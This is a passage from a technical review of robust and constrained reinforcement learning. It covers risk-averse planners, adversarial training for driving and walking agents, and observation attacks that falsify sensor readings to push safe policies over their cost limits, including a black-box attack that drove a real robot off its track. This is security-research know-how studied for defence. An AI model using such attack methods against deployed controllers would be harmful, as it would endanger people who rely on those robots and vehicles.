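Chow and colleagues also tested route choice directly. Their agent crossed a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5 percent of its moves went in a random direction. Each move added 1 to the run's total cost, while hitting an obstacle added 40 and ended the run. One planner minimised the average cost of all runs, and the other minimised the average cost of the worst 11 percent.

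Both planners worked from an accurate map. In the test, each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of moving to a neighbouring cell, to simulate measurement errors in the map. Out of 400 runs, the ordinary planner's policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse planner's failed 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.14 for the ordinary policy and 18.88 for the risk-averse one.

This difference of 4 percent understates the length of the detour. The costs must be discounted, because the destination is 48 rows from the start and each move costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless run would cost only 20, so late moves add little to the total. The detour adds about ten moves to a route of about 50, or roughly a fifth.

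This is better evidence of global robustness than the racing results, because the agent chose a different path and still reached its destination in almost every run. The equivalence theorem doesn't fully explain the result, because a displaced obstacle makes a cell deadly that was completely safe in the planner's model, and the budgeted adversary can't do that. The risk-averse policy probably succeeded because a path that leaves room for random moves also leaves room for errors in the map. The test used only one map, start and destination, so it doesn't show how often a policy can be this cautious with so little loss in performance.

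### Driving faster with fewer crashes

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combined CVaR with an ensemble of networks to train a real one-tenth-scale car. Each network predicts a distribution of returns, and the method pools these distributions before averaging the worst outcomes. If only one network predicts that the car will roll over, the pool's mean hardly changes, but that network's bad outcomes make up much of the worst tenth. The car therefore avoids both known dangers and unfamiliar situations. The method also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the networks' predictions become more certain.

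On a simulated flat plain, the car failed 69 times during training and reached a final speed of 6.81 m/s, while a standard learner failed 287 times and reached 5.87 m/s. The car failed 122 times without the part that handles disagreement and 108 times without the gradual speed limit. In real-world training, the car failed twice and reached 3.32 m/s, while the standard learner failed four times and reached 2.92 m/s. So few failures on one course are weak evidence.

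In these experiments, caution therefore didn't reduce the car's final speed. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the networks can learn the value of ordinary driving more accurately when the car crashes less in training. But performance dropped sharply when the car was extremely cautious, considering only the worst 5 percent of outcomes or fewer. Stachowicz and Levine also show one example of recovery, in which the car starts to roll and saves itself by steering in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do. They don't report how often this works.

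### When the adversary should attack

RARARL's adversary tries to lower the driver's total reward, including the part for speed. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an adversary may waste its attacks on slowing the car down. The paper's own adversary earns a point only for a safety failure, such as a collision, and can attack only a limited number of times per run. It attacks by falsifying the car's observations of its own movement and of the six nearest vehicles. The driver still earns reward for speed and loses a point for a collision.

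The driver experiences few attacks, so Wei and colleagues store attacked and ordinary steps separately and train on both. They also penalise the driver if a false reading changes its behaviour too much. The driver collided in 3.67 percent of runs under attack, 46.1 percent less often than drivers trained with earlier methods. When the adversary attacked continuously, it succeeded about as often as drivers trained with the best earlier methods and collided 26.83 percent less often. The driver controls only the car's acceleration, so these results are evidence about braking in time, not choosing a safer lane.

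The RACER method described earlier, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, has no connection with the small car. Its penalty for attacking a robot in danger is part of the adversary's reward:

−(robot's reward + *R*(*s*))

*R*(*s*) is a weighted sum of the amounts by which the robot violates certain limits, and training adjusts the weights. For the walking robot, the sum grows when the torso is lower than 1.2 metres or not fully upright, or when the speed is above 2 m/s. Suppose a push would cut the robot's reward from 0.8 to 0.2 but raise *R* from 0 to 1. The adversary's reward would fall from −0.8 to −1.2, so training would discourage the push. The speed limit is an odd choice for a running task, because it adds to the adversary's reward for slowing the robot down.

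In the earlier test against newly trained adversaries, RACER's scores were even higher than those of a standard agent that faced no attack:

| Task | Standard agent, no attack | RACER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 261 | 300 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 | 190 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 | 310 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 499 |

Either RACER's training also improved ordinary performance or the adversaries in the test were too weak to do much harm. The differences on the first two tasks are also smaller than the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues report that the risk term mainly sped up early learning, while their penalty on disagreement between the two value networks mainly stabilized training.

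In RARARL, Pan and colleagues got their best result with an adversary that sought risk, while in the 2026 version of RACER, Wu and colleagues found that stronger attacks in risky states made training much worse. These results may not conflict, because the papers measured risk differently. RARARL's adversary looks for situations where its predictions are uncertain, and many of these may still be recoverable, whereas a walking robot with a low torso has often already begun to fall. The timing of the attacks also differed. The racing driver practised alone for 550,000 steps and then had ten actions to recover after each attack, while the walking robot's adversary could push at every step. A risk-seeking adversary may therefore be useful only if the agent has enough time to recover between attacks, but neither paper tested this.

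## Tasks with safety limits: attacks that tempt a policy to break them

An engineer who wants few accidents can also set an explicit limit on them. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores for each run. The reward measures progress on the task, and a separate cost counts safety violations, such as collisions or steps above a speed limit. The agent then has to

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ κ

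The engineer chooses the cost limit κ, and so decides how much risk counts as excessive, which the definition of global robustness leaves open.

In the earlier gust example with *r* = 0.5, crossing the bridge earns 8.5 points on average and ends in a fall in 15 percent of runs, while the detour always earns 8. Suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and the limit κ is 0.05. An agent that always crosses has an expected cost of 0.15 and breaks the limit, while one that always takes the detour has a cost of 0.

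Many methods turn the limit into a penalty. They maximise return − λ × (cost − κ), raising the penalty λ while the cost is above κ and lowering it while the cost is below. In the example, the bridge beats the detour while 8.5 − 0.15λ is above 8, so the agent switches to the detour when the penalty for a fall exceeds about 3.3 points.

### Why the best permitted policy sits on the limit

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy within the limit. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit. Always crossing the bridge is tempting when the limit κ is 0.05. When κ is 0.15 or above, no policy is tempting, and the agent can maximise its return without breaking the limit.

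If a tempting policy exists, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. To prove this, Liu and colleagues suppose that its cost is lower. The agent could then toss a weighted coin before each run and follow the tempting policy with probability

(κ − permitted policy's cost) / (tempting policy's cost − permitted policy's cost)

and the permitted policy otherwise. This mixture has a cost of exactly κ and a higher return than the permitted policy, which therefore wasn't the best. At the fork, the probability is 0.05/0.15, or one third. The agent crosses in every third run, falls in 5 percent of all runs, and averages 8.17 points instead of 8.

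The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can still exceed it. The proof also requires an agent that can toss the coin and remember the result. Without a coin, the agent at the fork would have to take the detour every time, at a cost of 0. Liu and colleagues note that the coin is unnecessary in most environments, because they have intermediate policies whose cost is exactly κ.

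If a policy's cost is already at the safety limit, any attack that raises it makes the policy unsafe. Even a cost of 0 doesn't guarantee a safe distance from danger. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that the cost usually counts only collisions. A car that passes one centimetre from a wall then has the same cost as one that passes a metre away, unless the designer includes distance in the cost.

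### Attacks on reward, cost and actions

Liu and colleagues tested constrained policies with observation attacks that shift each sensor reading by at most ε. They trained one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost, and compared three main attacks:

- The **cost-raising attack** looks for false readings that lead the policy to actions with a high estimated cost.
- The **reward-raising attack** looks for readings that lead it to actions with a high estimated reward.
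- The **action-disrupting attack** looks for readings that change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible. Researchers had already used it against policies without a cost limit.

An attack can make an agent unsafe by helping it earn more reward. If the agent already follows the best policy that the safety limit permits, any attack that raises its return must push it over the limit. For example, a speed reading that is slightly too low could make a car drive too fast.

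Such an attack is also hard to notice. Operators can usually monitor speed or progress continuously, but may learn of a safety violation only after a collision. An alarm for low reward would not detect the attack, and although an alarm for unusually high reward might, Liu and colleagues argue that a suitable threshold for it is harder to choose.

In the Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for fast progress between two boundaries. Each step outside the boundaries adds 1 to the cost, and so does each step above the speed limit. In Car-Circle, the car earns the most reward by driving fast around a circle, but the permitted area is a strip narrower than the circle, and each step outside the strip adds 1 to the cost. Drone-Run is like Car-Run, but with a drone. Runs last 200 steps in Car-Run, 300 in Car-Circle and 100 in Drone-Run. The cost limit in training was 5.

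The table gives the reward and cost per run, averaged over five training seeds, for ordinary constrained policies with no defence against attacks. The attack size ε was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the drone.

| Attack | Car-Run: reward / cost | Car-Circle: reward / cost | Drone-Run: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 561 / 0.2 | 447 / 1.3 | 346 / 0 |
| Random noise | 553 / 16.7 | 404 / 29.6 | 347 / 20.5 |
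| Action-disrupting | 501 / 0.04 | 181 / 4.9 | 351 / 48.3 |
| Cost-raising | 625 / 184.0 | 248 / 38.6 | 340 / 79.0 |
| Reward-raising | 625 / 184.1 | 296 / 89.2 | 359 / 78.8 |

On Car-Run, the reward-raising attack increased the reward by 11 percent and the cost from almost nothing to 184. The cost counts every step above the speed limit equally, so the car was probably speeding in about 184 of the 200 steps, but not necessarily by much. Since the reward mainly measures progress, the car may have been only about 11 percent faster than before.

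The undisturbed car's cost was 0.2, below the 5 that training allowed. But the car must have been driving close to the speed limit if such a small increase was enough to break that limit at nearly every step.

The action-disrupting attack lowered the car's reward by 11 percent on Car-Run and 60 percent on Car-Circle, but the safety cost stayed below 5 on both tasks. A slow car earns little reward, but it also rarely speeds or reaches the edge of the permitted area. Random noise caused more violations, even though the action-disrupting attack would rank as the most harmful on both car tasks by reward alone. On Drone-Run, the action-disrupting attack left the reward almost unchanged and raised the cost to 48.

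Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that directly minimises the reward. It lowered the reward by 12 percent on Car-Run and 24 percent on Drone-Run but caused no safety violations. Many robustness tests use this kind of adversary, and they can miss dangerous behaviour for the same reason that an attacker trained to lower ANYmal's return kept the robot on its feet.

The reward-raising attack lowered the reward on Car-Circle by a third, perhaps because the critic's estimates assume that the attack stops after the current step. The same attack also caused more than twice as much cost there as the cost-raising attack. The cost-raising attack therefore didn't find the worst readings, and a better attacker could probably do more harm than the table shows.

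Policies trained with three other constrained algorithms also broke the limit on both car tasks under attack. For one of these algorithms, Liu and colleagues varied how random the actions were, and more randomness did not help.

### The price of staying within the limit

To make the policies more robust, Liu and colleagues trained them on readings falsified by either the cost-raising or the reward-raising attack. They increased ε gradually so that the policies wouldn't become too cautious early on. For comparison, they trained other policies with random noise or with SA, the penalty that makes a policy smooth. SA normally uses the action-disrupting attack, but they also tried it with the cost-raising one.

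| Training | Car-Run: undisturbed reward | Car-Run: cost under cost-raising / reward-raising attack | Car-Circle: undisturbed reward | Car-Circle: cost under cost-raising / reward-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561 | 184 / 184 | 447 | 39 / 89 |
| Random noise | 557 | 184 / 184 | 430 | 71 / 95 |
| SA | 534 | 14 / 12 | 436 | 126 / 94 |
| SA with cost-raising attack | 552 | 3.3 / 2.7 | 439 | 91 / 88 |
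| Against cost-raising attack | 506 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 270 | 1.4 / 9.0 |
| Against reward-raising attack | 498 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 275 | 2.2 / 1.7 |

On Car-Run, training against the cost-raising attack nearly eliminated violations but lowered the undisturbed reward by 10 percent, from 561 to 506. The reward-raising attack increased this car's reward to 549, still less than the ordinary car earned undisturbed. Without an attack, the car trained this way drove slowly enough that it stayed below the speed limit even when false readings made it speed up.

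Driving slowly is probably only part of the explanation. A policy trained with FOCOPS, one of the other constrained algorithms, had almost the same undisturbed reward, 509, but a cost of 25 under the reward-raising attack. Adversarial training may therefore also have made the car react less to false readings.

SA with the cost-raising attack was a good compromise on Car-Run. Its average cost stayed below the limit of 5 under both attacks, and it lost only 2 percent of the undisturbed reward. An engineer might prefer it if a few violations per run are acceptable, but avoiding them entirely would require adversarial training.

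On Car-Circle, neither version of SA prevented violations. Training against the cost-raising attack reduced the cost under the reward-raising attack to 9, which is still above the limit, and lowered the undisturbed reward by 40 percent. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the worst cost-raising attack is safe against every attack of the same size, so the attack used in training evidently wasn't the worst one. Policies trained against the reward-raising attack stayed within the limit under both attacks and earned slightly more reward.

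At least some of the 40 percent loss was avoidable. Liu and colleagues trained a FOCOPS policy against the reward-raising attack, and it earned 306 points undisturbed, 36 more than the policy trained against the cost-raising attack. It also had fewer violations, with a cost of at most 1.6 under either attack. Nobody has computed the best possible reward for a policy that resists these attacks, so it is unknown how much of the remaining loss is necessary.

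Liu and colleagues also tried SA with the reward-raising attack, but the policy learned almost nothing on some tasks, earning 0.3 points on Drone-Run. According to them, this attack shows the policy readings typical of high-reward states, and the penalty then teaches it to act in those states as it would in worse ones.

The slower car on Car-Run is an example of local robustness, like an agent that keeps to the middle of the bridge. Car-Circle gives the car more of a choice: it can follow the full circle or cut off the parts outside the permitted strip. Without disturbances, the ordinary policy gave up reward to stay almost entirely inside the strip, as global robustness requires, but under attack it no longer did. Liu and colleagues report only rewards and costs, so we can't tell whether the adversarially trained car took a different path or followed the same one more slowly.

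### A bound that barely depends on the danger

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the harm that a single false reading can do. If the adversary attacks only in the current state, the expected cost from there on rises by at most

2*L*ε × (*p* × *C* + γ*C*/(1 − γ))

*L* measures how sharply the action probabilities change with the readings, *C* is the highest possible cost of one step, and *p* is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state in the next step. The first factor bounds how much a false reading can change the action probabilities. The bracket bounds the cost that can follow any action. Its first term covers the next step, and its second covers all later steps.

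They read *p* as a reason for a policy to stay away from unsafe states, which is sensible advice, but the bound gives it little support. With γ = 0.99 and *C* = 1, the second term is 99, so the bracket rises only from 99 to 100 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. At the experiments' γ of 0.995, it rises only from 199 to 200. The bound is therefore almost the same on open ground as at the edge of the bridge.

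The problem is in the last step of the proof, which assumes the highest possible cost at every later step, even for a policy that recovers at once. The line before it uses the policy's own expected later cost. Suppose this cost is at most 0.5 wherever the next step may lead. At γ = 0.99, the bracket then rises from about 0.5 to 1.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so the bound depends strongly on the danger of the next step. This earlier form of the bound is also lower for locally robust policies, because they recover well and so have a low later cost.

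A second, even looser bound covers attacks throughout a run. With the same γ and *C*, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, and the bound falls below 100 only if the false readings change the action probabilities by less than about a quarter of a percent. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals the cost limit when there is no attack or when the policy always acts the same way, but this doesn't make it accurate for realistic attacks.

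The evidence for keeping a margin therefore has to come from experiments. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested slower Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS. In undisturbed runs of 300 steps, these policies earned 721 to 794 points, compared with 853 for a faster ordinary policy. They had no violations at attack sizes up to 0.10. At 0.20, their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

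### New attacks on the same defences

The attackers in the 2022 experiments had access to the policy and its critics. Fan and colleagues asked what an attacker could do with only 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task. Their attack works as follows:

1. One network learns to predict the next readings from the current readings and action.
2. A substitute policy practises the task in the simulator, while another network learns to distinguish its states from those in the safe recordings.
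3. During the attack, the attacker looks for false readings that would lead the substitute policy into a state unlike the safe ones, and gives these readings to the real policy.

The attack works if the real policy reacts to the false readings much as the substitute does. On Drone-Run, larger attacks raised the cost from 9 to 256, while the reward under attack rose from 829 to 964, so the largest attack would look the mildest if judged by reward alone. In a driving simulator, a car exceeded its speed limit far more often under attack, but its reward fell by at most 4 percent.

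The total cost can be misleading too. On Drone-Circle, attacks above a certain size produced a lower total cost because most runs ended early. The share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent as the attack grew, while the cost per step almost tripled. A tester therefore needs the cost per step and the number of early endings as well as the total.

Fan and colleagues also attacked defended policies that Liu's group had released. They used an ε of 0.10, twice the size in the original Car-Circle training and four times the size for the drones. The table gives the average cost per run:

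| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Against reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| SA | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA with cost-raising attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training, the best defence in the 2022 experiments, gave little protection here and worsened results on Drone-Run, perhaps because the attacks were larger than those in training. SA with the cost-raising attack did best, but smoothing sharply reduced the undisturbed reward, from 1,137 to 553 on Drone-Run.

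SA may also have succeeded on Car-Circle partly because the new attack was too weak to expose the policy's weakness. In the 2022 experiments, policies trained this way had an average cost of 91 under a cost-raising attack half the size. Fan and colleagues tested only one policy per defence and task, so this policy may also have been unusually robust.

They also attacked a small physical robot that drove around an indoor track. The attack altered the numbers that encode the robot's camera image and motion, not the image itself. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 trials. It stayed on the track in all 20 trials without an attack and in all 5 with random noise of the same size.

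*TCRL* gives another example of a defence that fails against an unfamiliar attack. The more its adversary shifts the readings at one step, the more it may change them at the next, so the attack can start small and become stronger. On Ball-Run, a version of Car-Run with a rolling ball, policies trained against the cost-raising attack had a cost of 4.6 under that attack but 29.3 under the new one. On Ball-Circle, the cost rose from 8.6 to 25.3. It hardly changed on Car-Run and Car-Circle.

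TCRL's policies had costs between 0.2 and 3.8 under the new attack on the four tasks. Under the cost-raising attack, they did worse on every task than the policies trained against that attack, and their cost on Ball-Circle was 15.6. Each defence worked best against the kind of attack it was designed for.

### Keeping the limit when the physics change

Even without an attack on its readings, a policy that stays within a cost limit in a simulator may exceed it on a real robot. Robust constrained Markov decision processes address this by combining a cost limit with an uncertainty set. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), the agent aims to maximise its worst-case return while staying within each limit under the worst-case dynamics.

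The worst case for the return may differ from the worst case for the cost. Suppose the agent at the windy fork crosses the bridge in 5 percent of runs. Its expected return is 7.6 in a west wind and 6.2 in an east wind, so the east wind is worse for the return, but only the west wind makes the agent fall. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, 2025) points out that ordinary robust value iteration can't simply combine return and cost into one score. Ganguly's method reduces the worst-case cost whenever the policy breaks the limit, and otherwise increases the worst-case return. It provably finds a nearly optimal policy within the limit, although halving the permitted shortfall in return takes about four times as many iterations.

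Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* limits the worst-case peak cost instead of the total cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* lets an adversary with its own policy help determine the next state, and requires the agent to stay safe whatever the adversary does.

For robots, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler method based on domain randomisation. Ordinary domain randomisation keeps the average cost over many simulated environments within the limit, but the real cost may be higher than that average. SPiDR therefore raises the cost of actions whose results are uncertain:

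training cost = ordinary cost + λ × disagreement between simulators

Here λ is a fixed weight, not the penalty for breaking the limit. At each step, several simulators with different physical settings predict the next state, and the variance of their predictions measures the disagreement. The policy then avoids situations where their predictions differ, such as the moments before a robot stumbles.

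On a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit. Domain randomisation clearly exceeded the limit on both, although it had stayed within it in simulation. SPiDR also earned more reward on the race car, because the policy trained with domain randomisation often drove too fast and overshot its target. Each policy was tested in only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

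In theory, SPiDR guarantees that the real robot stays within the safety limit if the penalty is at least as large as the possible effect of the simulators' errors. But disagreement between the simulators may not reveal an error they all share, just as the racing driver's ten heads could all miss the same danger. The method can also be too cautious, because the simulators may disagree about a region that is actually safe.

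Avoiding uncertain regions could lead a robot to choose a safer route, but the experiments measured rewards and costs rather than route choices. The race car's advantage came at least partly from driving more slowly, which is more like keeping to the middle of the bridge than taking the detour.
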